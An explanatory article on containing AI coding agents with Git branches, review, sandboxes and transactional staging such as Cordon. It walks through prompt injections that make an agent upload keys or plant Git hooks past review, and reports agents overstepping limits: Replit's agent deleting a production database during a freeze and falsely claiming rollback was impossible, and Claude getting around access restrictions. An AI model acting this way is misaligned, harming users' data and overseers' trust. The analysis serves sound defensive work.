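# Isolated branches and review before merge as containment for AI coding agents

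## Branches, pull requests, coding agents and prompt injection

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Devin, is an AI system that reads a codebase, runs commands and edits files over many steps to complete a task. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, such tools in 2026 run shell commands, install packages, use the network and push branches on their own. Many developers also switch on a mode that accepts every action automatically, so the agent operates with the developer's full permissions. A common precaution is to let the agent work on a separate copy of the code and add its changes to the shared version only after review. Programmers developed this practice before coding agents existed, to check one another's changes. It uses features of Git, a version control system, and of hosting platforms such as GitHub.

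### How Git stores and joins versions

A Git repository holds a project's files and a record of their earlier versions, stored as commits. According to Git's own introduction, each commit is a snapshot of all the files at one moment, with a link to the existing copy of any file that has not changed. Most older systems instead kept a list of the changes to each file.

Git names each snapshot by a hash of its content. A hash is a short string of fixed length computed from any amount of data, and changing a single character of the data gives a different string. In an example from Git's *Branches in a Nutshell*, committing a directory of three files creates five objects: one for the contents of each file, one that lists the file names, and a commit object. The commit object points to the list and holds the author's name, a message and the names of any parents, which are the commits directly before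 it. Since a commit's name depends on its content, including its parents' names, altering an old commit changes its name and the name of every commit built on it.

A reviewer who approves a commit approves one exact state of the files. That guarantee depends on the strength of Git's hash function. Git has long used SHA-1, which the US standards institute NIST deprecated in 2011, and plans to make the newer SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0. That version had not been released by early December 2026, when *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) reported a first preview of version 2.98.

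A branch is a separate line of changes. Git stores it as a pointer, a 41-byte file that contains the name of one commit. When a developer commits on a branch, Git moves that branch's pointer to the new commit and leaves all other branches unchanged. The main branch is the shared line of development from which a team builds and releases its software, but Git gives it no special status, so any protection has to be added separately.

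A Git folder has one branch open at a time. A developer and an agent can work side by side by using a worktree, which is a second folder with its own branch open. Both folders are still attached to the same repository.

A diff is the line-by-line difference between a proposed version and the current one. According to Git's glossary, Git stores states, not changes, so it computes a diff by comparing two snapshots. The diff shows which lines differ but not how they came to differ, and it omits any action that left the files unchanged.

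Merging a branch brings its changes into another branch. Git finds the changes made on both branches since they diverged and combines them, usually in a new commit whose parents are the latest commits on each branch. If the changes conflict, a person may have to resolve them by hand. If the main branch has no new commits since the branches diverged, Git can instead move its pointer forward to the other branch's latest commit.

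### Pull requests, checks and protected branches

Nothing described so far requires anyone to look at a change before merging it. Hosting platforms provide a way to require review, starting with the pull request, a proposal to merge a branch. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, each pull request has a page with the diff, on which reviewers can comment line by line, a discussion, the branch's commits, the results of automatic checks and a box showing what still blocks the merge. The author can respond to criticism by adding commits, which update the pull request.

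The automatic checks are mostly continuous integration (CI). A server builds the proposed code and runs the project's tests on it, and the platform shows the results in the pull request. GitHub's *Continuous integration* describes a change that passes every test as ready for a team member to review or merge. A pass is evidence only about what the tests exercise.

Opening a pull request is only a custom until the platform enforces it. The platform allows changes to a protected branch only when set rules are met, and a team can require a number of approving reviews, successful checks or both. Once a team requires reviews, collaborators can change the branch only through an approved pull request. But GitHub's *About protected branches* presents required review as an option that is off by default. A default rule just prevents people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. The rules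 also do not apply to repository administrators by default. That exemption probably seemed harmless when administrators typed their own commands, but it seems riskier when an agent uses an administrator's login.

### The agent's loop

A coding agent has two parts, a language model that produces text and a surrounding program that carries out what the text requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how they interact in OpenAI's Codex:

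1. The program puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool request. A single task can involve hundreds of rounds.

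Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Only one of these six steps edits a file. The others are reads and commands, and Claude Code can run anything its user could run from the command line.

Everything the agent reads while it works, including error messages and strangers' bug reports, goes into the same prompt as the user's request. This makes prompt injection possible, where somebody puts text where an AI system will read it, worded so that the system follows it as an instruction. The Record, a security news site, reported an example from a British government warning in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it for interview.

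Codex labels the parts of its prompt by priority, and researchers train models to favour real instructions over text in the data that looks like instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that such measures add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not inherently make one. The centre prefers to think of the model as a deputy that holds someone else's authority and that outsiders can confuse into using it for an attacker.

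### Copy, work, review, merge or discard

Put the agent and the pull request together and the arrangement has four steps.

1. Copy: the agent receives a branch of its own, often in a separate folder or on a temporary machine.
2. Work: the agent runs its loop there and commits the result to the branch.
3. Review: CI tests the branch, and a reviewer reads the diff in a pull request.
4. Merge or discard: the team merges the branch into the main branch, or closes the pull request and deletes the branch.

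GitHub sells a version of this called Copilot cloud agent. The agent works in a temporary environment and can push only to a new branch or to the branch of the pull request where a user invoked it, so it cannot push directly to the main branch. GitHub tells users to review and test the agent's work before merging it.

Suppose a bookshop's software reads order dates with the day first, and its parser fails when the day has a single digit, as in 5/12/2026 for 5 December. The main branch points to a commit whose name begins with 7c1e. A developer asks an agent to fix the parser, and the agent changes three files on a branch called fix-dates. It correctly adds support for single-digit days to the parser. It also adds a harmless test with the date 7/7/2026 to the test file. Finally, it wrongly changes the default order in the settings file from day first to month first, so the software now reads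 an order from 5 December as one from 12 May.

CI passes because the new test uses a date that reads the same in either order and the older tests all spell out the month. The reviewer reads the diff, sees what the changed line in the settings file would do to the shop's orders, and rejects the branch. The main branch still points to 7c1e, so the next release comes from the same files as the last. The shop has lost some computing time and part of the reviewer's morning. It has also lost the two good changes, unless they are in separate commits and somebody copies those to another branch, which Git users call cherry-picking.

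### Two claims about containment

It is tempting to conclude from the bookshop that the arrangement contains the agent. That could mean either of two things:

1. Mistakes in files do not reach the main branch unreviewed.
2. An agent following planted instructions can do no harm beyond its branch.

The claim about mistakes is modest, and a platform can come close to guaranteeing it by making every route into the main branch pass through a review. GitHub does roughly this when approvals are required and administrators are not exempt. But the claim covers only unreviewed mistakes. It would still have been true if the bookshop's reviewer had skimmed past the settings file and let the wrong default into the next release.

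The claim about planted instructions is far stronger because it covers everything an agent could do while it runs, so one counterexample refutes it. Suppose the bookshop developer's request points the agent to a bug report filed by a stranger. A line near the bottom asks AI tools to start by uploading the file that holds the developer's login keys to a certain web address, supposedly for diagnostics. The agent uploads the file, then repairs the parser, correctly this time, and leaves the settings file alone. The diff shows two sound changes and CI passes. The stranger has the keys whether the reviewer approves the branch or discards it.

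The UT Austin lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* describe a very similar attack, in which a comment in a proposed test file directs AI reviewers to upload a private key. According to the slides, a worktree combined with saved checkpoints does "nothing" against this attack. Their general rule is that "recovery tools restore files, not privacy".

Part of the explanation is that the harm occurs outside the branch. A branch determines which pointer moves when the agent commits, but it doesn't limit which files the agent's commands can read or which computers they can contact. GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests* recommends a branch for isolating work "without affecting other branches", a claim that covers only other branches. An external effect is an action whose result lies outside the isolated copy, such as an upload, a message to a customer or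 a write to a live database.

Review also comes too late to prevent external effects, which happen in the second of the four steps, while review is the third. A reviewer can still keep file changes out of the main branch, but the upload has already happened. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own product. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore the file later, but it cannot undo actions on databases, other online services or deployments.

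The two claims differ in both the cause of the harm and where it occurs, and these can combine in other ways. An agent that nobody has attacked can still misread its task and delete records from a live database. The claim about mistakes doesn't cover this case because it concerns files. Planted instructions can also target the code, for example by having the agent add a weakness to the parser. That change has to pass review, and the reviewer may or may not notice the weakness.

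According to the UT Austin slides, two other measures can stop the upload. One restricts which files the agent can read, which would have kept the keys out of reach, and the other restricts which network addresses it can contact. GitHub gives its Copilot agent a firewall by default, in addition to limiting where it can push, and says the firewall is meant to keep code and other sensitive data from leaking. This suggests that the branch alone doesn't prevent leaks. If a team turned the firewall off, every change to the main branch would still need the team's approval, but the agent could contact the stranger's server.

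## What the isolated copy holds back and what it shares

Two decades before coding agents, security researchers built private copies so people could try downloaded programs they did not trust. The user ran the program, looked at its changes, and kept or discarded them. These copies covered far more of the machine than a Git branch does.

### One-way isolation

*Isolated Program Execution* (Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, 2003) presents Alcatraz, a Linux tool that intercepts an untrusted program's file operations. The program reads the real files, but its changes go to a private store that other programs cannot see. At the end, the user receives a list of the changed files, can open any of them, and either commits the changes to the real system or discards them.

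Sun, Liang and colleagues (2005), in *One-way Isolation*, developed the idea into what they called a safe execution environment. The isolation is one-way because the program sees the host (the real system), while the host does not see the program's changes. If H(f) is the host's version of a file f and D(f) is the private version, the program's view V is:

V(f) = D(f) if the program has changed f, and H(f) otherwise.

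Deleting or creating a file counts as changing it. Suppose a program run this way edits the bookshop's parser and adds a test file. The private store then holds two files. If the program reads the parser again, it gets its own version, but it still reads the unchanged settings file directly from the host. The store grows with the number of changes, not with the size of the disk.

Sun and colleagues blocked only the operations they could not redirect, such as messages to other running programs. Blocking all writes would have been simpler, but they judged that most non-trivial programs would then fail, because a program that saves a file expects to find its own text there later.

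Liang, Sun and colleagues (2009) tested the review step in *Alcatraz* by planting an attack in a photo album program. The altered program added a key to the file that lists who may log in to the user's account, which would have let an attacker in later. The addition was easy to spot in the list of changes, and the researchers discarded the run.

The list would not have included the bookshop's upload, which changed no files. The researchers said their goal was integrity (no unwanted changes to the system), not confidentiality. Alcatraz did restrict network access, mostly to connections that the user had redirected in advance. It could also allow services that only answer queries, such as name servers and informational websites. Allowing these queries is safe for integrity, but a program can still leak a secret by putting it in the address it asks for.

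Liang and colleagues also worried that an untrusted program could edit a start-up file in its private copy so that the reviewer's usual commands would run doctored versions and display false results. They therefore ran the viewing tools outside the isolated environment, with read-only access to the private files. The same precaution makes sense for anyone who inspects an agent's work from inside the agent's folder.

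### Committing when the host has changed

People and other programs keep changing the real files while the isolated program runs, so a commit might overwrite newer work or bring in results computed from old data. Sun and colleagues compared three rules for deciding when it is safe to commit without asking the user.

The strictest rule requires that neither side has read or changed anything the other side changed. It rejects some harmless cases, such as when the program first read a file after the host's last change to it and so worked from the current version.

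Databases use a looser rule called serialisability, which only requires the result to match some order in which one side did all its work before the other began. Suppose the program edits a file and someone outside deletes it. The rule allows the edit to come first and the deletion second, in which case the file that the user has just inspected and approved would vanish.

Sun and colleagues therefore accepted only the order in which the host goes first. The outcome must be the same as if the program had done all its work in an instant at the moment of the commit. This holds if, for every file f that the program read:

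time of the first read of f inside > time of the last change to f outside.

Suppose the program reads the bookshop's settings file at 10:00 and a developer changes that file at 10:05. The environment will not automatically commit the program's changes at 10:30, because the program may have relied on the old settings. If the program had first read the file at 10:10, the commit would go through. Adding a line to the end of a file counts as reading it and then writing it, so there is also a conflict if the program and a developer both add lines to the same file.

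The rule is stricter than a Git merge in this respect. Git keeps no record of what an agent read, so it can merge a parser written for the old settings with the developer's new settings and report no conflict. Parallel branches make this problem more common.

If the rule fails, the user can discard the work, run the program again on a fresh copy or resolve the conflicts by hand. Running it again often works, since the outside change was probably a one-off and the program will most likely do the same thing again. A coding agent is less likely to repeat its work exactly, because the language model may write a different change the second time, and then somebody has to review the new change.

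The slowdown was modest when the isolation was built into the operating system's kernel. Liang and colleagues found that this version slowed a document viewer and an archiving tool by 3 to 12%, a web server by about 2% and a benchmark that creates and deletes many files by 18%. A version that users could run without administrator rights slowed the viewer and the archiver by 30 to 80% and the web server by about 40%. The commit took almost no time.

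### Five degrees of isolation

Developers rarely run coding agents in a system like Alcatraz and usually choose one of five more familiar arrangements. The table gives the usual defaults for each. In the first three, the agent runs under the developer's own account.

| Arrangement | Files | Git configuration and hooks | Credentials | Running processes | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New branch, same folder | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
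| Worktree | Separate working folder; rest of the disk shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Separate clone | Separate folder and repository; rest of the disk shared | Separate for the repository; user-wide settings shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Container | Separate, except for folders the user connects | Separate, unless the user connects the original repository | Separate, unless the user passes them in | Separate, but on the host's kernel | Own network set-up, usually open to the internet |
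| Virtual machine | Separate, except for shared folders | Separate, if it has its own clone | Separate, unless the user copies them in | Separate, with its own kernel | Own network set-up, usually open to the internet |

The largest increase in isolation comes from moving from a clone to a container. The arrangements before the container differ only in how they organise Git's files, and in all of them the agent can use any login key and contact any server that the developer can. A container uses Linux kernel features called namespaces, which give a group of processes its own view of the system, and control groups, which limit the memory and processor time the group can use. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system. Either boundary can fail if the software enforcing it has a flaw.

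A virtual machine isolates in both directions, so the agent doesn't see the host's files either. That protects the developer's keys, but somebody has to recreate the project's tools and settings inside the machine and keep them up to date. Liang and colleagues gave this as a reason for preferring one-way isolation. However, one-way isolation leaves every secret on the host readable, so it depends heavily on its network limits. For an agent that might follow a stranger's instructions, the inconvenience of a virtual machine seems worth it.

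Containers and virtual machines protect only what is kept outside them. A coding agent needs access to the code it has to fix, and it also needs a credential for the hosting platform if it has to push a branch. If the network is open, the agent can send both to an outside party, even from a well-built container.

### Why a worktree is not a security boundary

Because a worktree gives the agent a folder of its own, it is easy to take it for a stronger separation than it is.

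According to Git's manual, a new worktree shares everything with the original repository except a few files. These include HEAD, which records the branch open in that folder, and the index, which holds the content prepared for the next commit. By default, Git will not open the same branch in two worktrees, which prevents accidents. But the branch pointers are shared, so the low-level command update-ref can move the local main branch from any worktree. A protected branch on GitHub is a separate pointer on another computer, so any damage to the local branch stays local until somebody pushes it.

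The configuration and hooks are a more serious problem. In a worktree, Git uses the hooks folder and main configuration file from the common repository and ignores any local ones. Hooks are programs that Git runs at certain points, such as after a developer switches branches, and some configuration settings can also make Git run shell commands.

Suppose the stranger's bug report had asked the bookshop's agent to install a hook, a script that Git runs after every branch switch. The agent writes the script into the shared hooks folder. The script doesn't appear in the diff, because Git leaves its own folder out of every snapshot. The reviewer rejects the branch and the developer deletes the worktree, but the script stays in the shared hooks folder. The next time the developer switches branches in the main folder, Git runs the script with the developer's permissions.

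*Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, a message to Git's mailing list in October 2017, described this route as a danger between people who share a repository, because someone with few privileges could run commands as someone with more. The message proposed that Git obey a setting in a repository's own configuration only if it was on a list of safe settings.

Git offers separate settings for each worktree, but a user has to turn them on. Even then, Git reads the common configuration file before the worktree's file, so a setting planted in the common file still takes effect unless the worktree's file overrides it.

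A separate clone is better isolated because it starts with its own configuration and hooks. According to Git's *docs*, cloning copies neither from the original. But the operating system grants access by user account, so an agent running under the developer's account can still write to the original repository by giving its full path. A developer who runs Git in the agent's clone also risks using configuration and hooks that the agent could have edited. Reading the pushed branch on the hosting platform avoids that risk.

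The program around the model can add limits that Git lacks. For example, Claude Code asks for approval before a session enters a path outside the repository's worktree folder, because, according to Anthropic's documentation, the session's write access moves with the session. Such a limit is incomplete unless it also covers shell commands, which can write files too.

### Files that Git ignores

In most projects, developers configure Git to leave some files out of its snapshots. These typically include a .env file that holds passwords for databases and online services, downloaded packages, and caches from earlier builds. A branch contains none of these files, and the consequences depend on how the isolated copy is set up.

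When the agent works on a new branch in the same folder, the ignored files stay where they are. If the agent edits .env or a downloaded package, the edit is still there when the developer switches back to the main branch. The diff doesn't show the edit, and deleting the agent's branch doesn't undo it.

Git fills a new worktree from a commit, so it starts without the ignored files. The agent has to install the packages again, and tests that need a password fail. Claude Code lets a project list ignored files to copy into every new worktree, and its documentation uses .env as an example. This is convenient, but it puts the passwords in the folder where the agent works.

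Leaving .env out of the worktree does not hide it from the agent, because the original is still in the developer's main folder and a text file at the top level of each worktree points to the main repository. Package managers also tend to keep their downloads in the user's home folder, outside every worktree and clone, so the agent and the developer may well share a cache.

### KISS Sorcar: a branch for every task

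*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source coding agent that creates a new branch with its own worktree for every task. The branch is named after the chat and the time. The agent makes its changes in the worktree, so the user's main folder stays as it was.

A developer often has unsaved business in the main folder, in the sense of edits not yet committed. A fresh worktree would lack them, so the agent would be working on an out-of-date version. KISS Sorcar handles this in three steps:

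1. It copies the uncommitted edits into the worktree and commits them there as a baseline.
2. The agent works from the baseline and adds its own changes.
3. At the merge, KISS Sorcar replays only the changes made after the baseline, using Git's cherry-pick.

If the bookshop's developer has half-rewritten the invoice page when the agent starts on the date parser, the baseline includes the half-written page, and the agent's tests run against that baseline. The merge brings over only the parser fix and leaves the invoice page for the developer to finish. This keeps unfinished work out of the main branch, but the agent never tested the merged version. If the fix uses a function that the developer has written but not committed, it works in the developer's folder and fails for everybody else.

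Several tasks can run at once, so a lock allows only one at a time to merge into a given repository. KISS Sorcar stores its records in Git, as branch names and configuration entries, and uses them to find unfinished work after a crash. The agent's shell can presumably edit those configuration entries, since worktrees share the configuration.

The agent can access the rest of the machine. It has a shell and a web browser, and the project includes 23 agents for services such as Slack, Gmail and WhatsApp. Because a worktree does not separate processes, the model's instructions include the ID of the agent's own process and an order never to kill it. This protects the process less reliably than a barrier would. For untrusted tasks, Sen has an option to run the agent's commands in a Docker container.

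KISS Sorcar cannot create a worktree if the folder is not in a Git repository, the repository has no commits, or HEAD is detached. A detached HEAD means that a specific commit is checked out instead of a branch, as happens when a developer goes back to an old release to look for a bug. In all three cases, the agent works directly in the user's folder. Sen calls this a "graceful fallback" because the agent should never fail because of Git.

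Engineers call this failing open, meaning that the work goes ahead even when the safeguard is unavailable. That is sensible for someone who wants a quick script in an empty folder, but wrong for a user who relies on isolation, because a request that was reversible yesterday may not be today. With a detached HEAD, Git can still compare the files with the last commit, but the agent's edits are mixed with the user's uncommitted ones. Without a repository, Git has no earlier version to compare with, and if the agent overwrites a file, the old text is lost unless the user has a backup.

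KISS Sorcar records whether each task used a worktree, but only after the task. A user who depends on isolation would need to check beforehand that the folder has a repository, a commit and an open branch. A safer design would ask the user before working in their folder.

### BranchFS and the proposed branch() call

A Git worktree doesn't cover ignored files or control the programs that an agent starts. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, argue that the operating system should handle both. Their example is an agent that tries several fixes in parallel and keeps the first one that works. Each attempt gets a "branch context", which combines a private view of the files with a group of processes.

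BranchFS, the file part of the design, has been built and works much like Alcatraz, keeping changed files in a private layer. For any other file, it looks through the parent branches and then the original folder. A marker records each deletion so that the deleted file doesn't reappear from a lower layer. Because BranchFS works on files and ignores Git's exclusion list, it also captures installed packages, caches and edits to .env within the folder it covers.

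Wang and Zheng's design handles outside changes differently from Alcatraz. In Alcatraz, Sun and colleagues refused to delay anything on the host, so they needed a rule for conflicts. Wang and Zheng make the parent folder read-only while branches exist, and the first branch to commit invalidates its siblings. This prevents conflicts, but it also stops the developer from editing the parent folder while the agents work.

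BranchFS is fast enough to give an agent a new branch for every step. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a folder of 100 files and 310 for a folder of 10,000. Committing took 317 microseconds for one kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte. Reading through BranchFS ran at 19% of the speed of reading directly in its regular mode and 82% in a faster one. These figures come from a single laptop-class machine, but one response from a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, much longer than creating or committing a branch.

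The process part exists only as a design for a new Linux system call, branch(), which would start several processes at once, each with its own branch of the files. When a branch ended, the kernel would stop every process in it. A process can leave an ordinary Linux process group, so a test server started by a discarded attempt might otherwise keep running. The call could also prevent one attempt from interfering with another's processes.

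Even the full design would leave gaps. A symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location, can lead the agent out of the branch to the real file if it gives a full path. The larger gap is external effects, such as requests to servers, messages to other programs and commands to devices. Wang and Zheng propose delaying these actions until the commit, as Sun and colleagues suggested for network services in 2005, but they leave this to future work.

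## What an agent does that a commit does not record

The isolated copies described so far do little to contain an agent's external effects, and the diff doesn't show them. A reviewer who treats an agent's branch like a colleague's can easily forget how much of the work happened outside the branch.

### A finished proposal and a series of actions

Unlike a person's commit, which is a finished proposal, an agent's run is a series of actions, many of which take effect immediately. In the table below, the invoker is the person who gave the agent its task.

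| | A person's commit | An agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| What Git records | The files, the parent commits, an author's name and a message | The same, and only for the files as they stand when the agent commits |
| When it takes effect | When somebody merges it | File edits at the merge, everything else when the command runs |
| Credentials | A login to push the branch | Any login or key within the agent's reach, often the invoker's own |
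| Speed and volume | Usually a handful of commits a day | Sometimes hundreds of rounds in one task, many of them with a command |
| Who answers for it | The author and the reviewer | The invoker and the reviewer, who may never have seen the commands |

People act outside commits too, so the comparison is a little unfair. A programmer fixing the bookshop's date parser might query the live database, email a supplier and install a package before committing anything, and none of this appears in the diff. Companies were also losing data to mistyped commands long before coding agents existed.

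Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) write in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that a single agent could in theory send a database hundreds or thousands of requests a second. In their own test, though, OpenAI's o3 model sent only about 13 queries per attempt on 22 tasks that each combined data from two databases. Most of these queries were to find out what the tables held or to try out part of an answer. Such trial and error does no harm while the agent only reads, but on a live service that accepts changes, each try may leave changes behind.

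Agents seem to differ in kind from human programmers in who knows about their actions. A programmer who ran a command on the live database can mention it in the pull request or answer a reviewer's question about it. The person who invoked an agent may not know that it ran the command. If asked afterwards, the agent generates a new account, which may be wrong, and running the task again may produce different actions. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, forthcoming 2027) recommends logging every model output and tool result so that a replay can use the recorded results instead of fresh ones. Programmers also forget and lie, but an employer can hold them to account for it, whereas the person who has to answer for an agent's deletion did not choose the command.

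Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, put the reviewer's difficulty in formal terms. Let H be everything that happened in a run, and let π(H) be the part of it that a certain check can see. Suppose H is acceptable and another history, H′, is not. If

π(H) = π(H′),

the check cannot reliably tell which of the two it is looking at. For the bookshop's reviewer, π(H) consists of the diff and the CI results, which can be the same with or without the upload of the login keys. Reading the diff more carefully doesn't help.

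### The Replit database, July 2025

In a well-known case that involved no attacker, an AI agent deleted an app's production database, which held its live data, on 18 July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*. The agent was part of Replit, a website where people build and publish software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build the app for his members. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, before the agent deleted the database. SaaStr says the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

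According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries returned no results. Fortune reported the agent's own explanation, that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause because the model generated the explanation afterward, in reply to Lemkin's questions.

The freeze existed only as instructions in a chat. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the platform did not remove its access to the database. Two days later he wrote that users could not enforce a freeze, and that the agent had broken another one seconds after he said so, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

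The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune described this as a manual recovery, and the AI Incident Database's summary still refers to significant data loss, but Lemkin's own posts and SaaStr's later article agree that he got the data back. The Stack quoted a passage from Replit's quick-start guide that correctly listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was easy to restore.

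A Git branch would have made no difference, because the deletion changed no file. The underlying fault was that the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The shared database probably also made recovery possible, because Replit's rollback covered the development environment, which included the live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a planning mode in which the agent could not change the code. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now change only the development database and reads live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure, such as deleting a column, reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags the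 changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. These rules cover the production database that Replit manages, but an app may also use an outside database whose address is among its stored secrets, and the agent could presumably still write to that one.

Recovery now has two separate parts. Returning to a checkpoint restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the live data. To recover live data, Replit lets the user pick any second within a window, seven days by default, and replaces the current data with the data from that moment. If the bookshop did this, it would also lose the records of orders placed since then, which customers would still expect it to fill.

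Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or got around restrictions on data and web access. These cases occurred on other organisations' websites, some run by US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

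### Why external effects resist rollback

Databases have long used transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. If the bookshop's software takes a book out of stock, starts to add it to an order and then crashes, the database restores the old stock figure. It can do this because one system controls all the data and can hold the changes back until the end.

A long transaction can make other programs wait for the data it uses. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 to address this problem, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones and gives each an operation that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the offsetting operations for the first three. This is a weaker guarantee than a single transaction provides, because other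 programs can see and use the results of a step before the system offsets it.

An agent's task is long and reaches systems that no single database controls. Mraz and colleagues sort the task's state by who can observe it and whether anyone can reverse it. Snapshots can restore the agent's own files. State in an outside service is visible to everyone who uses it, and the agent's side can withdraw a change only if the service still holds it as provisional.

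The options for an external effect are to delay it, check it before release, or compensate for it afterwards. Suppose an agent finds that a bookshop charged 40 customers twice and prepares 40 refunds. The shop can hold the refunds until the agent has finished and have somebody check them against the payment records. If the money has already gone out and ten of the refunds were wrong, the shop can only ask those ten customers to return it, and some of them won't.

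### Cordon: delay first, then check the whole task

Cordon, a research prototype by Chen and colleagues, sits between the agent and its tools and treats an entire task as one transaction. It mainly uses staged writes, which are actions that the system records as proposals and carries out only after checks. GitHub uses a similar idea for some of its agents' writes.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that investigates an outage, an example that fits the bookshop well. The shop's website is down, and a developer asks an agent to find the cause and tell the on-call staff on Slack, a chat service. One line of the log contains the key to the shop's payment service.

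1. The agent reads the log. Cordon gives the result a label and notes that it contains a secret.
2. The agent summarises the log. Cordon labels the summary too and records that it came from the log. This record of what came from what is the lineage.
3. The agent writes a note on how to repair the site. The file goes into shadow state, a private store like the one in Alcatraz.
4. The agent sends its message. Cordon puts the message in an effect outbox with its destination and lineage, and Slack receives nothing yet.
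5. The agent finishes, and Cordon checks the files, the message and the lineage together.

The lineage now contains the path

log → summary → Slack message.

One of Cordon's rules forbids any path from a secret to a destination that isn't authorized to receive it. If the on-call channel isn't authorized, Cordon cancels the message and discards the note. It can instead hold the message for a person to approve, and the approval applies only to that message and channel, for a limited time.

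Every step looked reasonable by itself, because an agent has to read logs to investigate an outage and the developer had asked for the message. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key would catch an exact copy but could miss one the agent had encoded or split in two. Cordon relies on where the text came from, so rewording the text does not get around it.

The general condition for a commit is

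commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Here T is the transaction, and C is what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do and what the system's policy allows. E is the set of external effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the task as a whole passes the checks, every external effect has yet to be released, and it can still undo every local change. It then moves the files into the real folder and releases the approved effects. After release, it can only record the effects and, where possible, help compensate for them.

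Checking lineage can flag harmless messages, which is the opposite weakness to a text filter's. A summary that omits the key still came from the log, so its lineage is the same as that of a message that includes the key. Someone then has to read the summary and decide whether to send it, or the on-call staff won't hear about the outage.

Delaying an action also works badly when the agent needs its result to continue. If the agent has to open a support ticket and quote its number in an email, it can't complete the email while the ticket is held back. Either the system has to release the ticket early, or the ticket service has to issue provisional numbers.

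### The test on 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows they modelled on tasks in existing benchmarks. Each workflow led the agent through several tools towards a harmful effect. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Cordon stopped it every time, while stand-ins for nine kinds of existing defence, such as prompt filters and sandboxes, stopped it in 14 workflows, detected it only afterwards in five and missed it in 26.

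In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added a line to a file that controls remote logins. The change was not evident from the request but appeared in shadow state, and Cordon blocked it. In another, a cleanup command deleted many files inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox would permit that, but Cordon limits how many files one task may delete.

A perfect score on a test that a system's designers wrote mostly shows that the system does what they meant it to do. Cordon's rules also define what counts as a violation in tests of this kind, so the system and the test use the same definition of danger. The comparison with other defences is even rougher, because each kind of defence seems to have been tested on only five of the workflows, and the stand-ins were the researchers' imitations of general approaches. The figure of 14 is therefore weak evidence of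 how many violations a team would stop by running several real products together. All 45 workflows were risky, so they cannot give a rate of false alarms, and none involved an attacker who had studied Cordon and was trying to evade it. The test is still good evidence that some violations are visible only across several steps.

On samples from two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. The average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it, including waiting time, when testers approved every action it held. But the agent used about a quarter fewer tokens with Cordon. Chen and colleagues attribute the token savings to stopping unsafe runs early, so a team whose tasks are mostly harmless shouldn't expect them.

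Chen and colleagues' comparison of Cordon with Git is more relevant to anyone who relies on branches. They scripted five kinds of failed agent step, ran each three times, tried to undo the damage and checked whether work could continue. After Git's restore command, a median of 73 differences remained in the folder, and work could not continue in any of the 15 trials. Git had restored the files it tracked but left the agent's new files in place. Adding Git's clean command removed those files, but three trials still failed because Git did not restore the file permissions. With Cordon, no differences remained and work could continue in all 15 trials.

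These guarantees cover only actions that pass through Cordon. If a tool cannot describe its effects, Cordon either rejects the call or records that something happened outside Cordon's control. By default, Cordon also blocks network access for the commands an agent runs and allows connections to listed addresses only when a tool declares that it needs them.

### Branches for databases

Some databases now offer branches too. Neon, which sells hosted Postgres databases, lets users branch their data much as Git branches files. As in BranchFS, a new branch stores only what changes, so creating one takes little time or storage even for a large database. If the Replit agent had been working in such a branch, it would have deleted a disposable copy.

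Liu and colleagues reported that at Neon, agents created 20 times more database branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks. They published only the ratios, so it's hard to know how many agents were involved or what sort of work they were doing. But the pattern fits an agent that tries several approaches and discards most of them, and it suggests that a database built for occasional human mistakes will have to undo changes constantly when agents use it.

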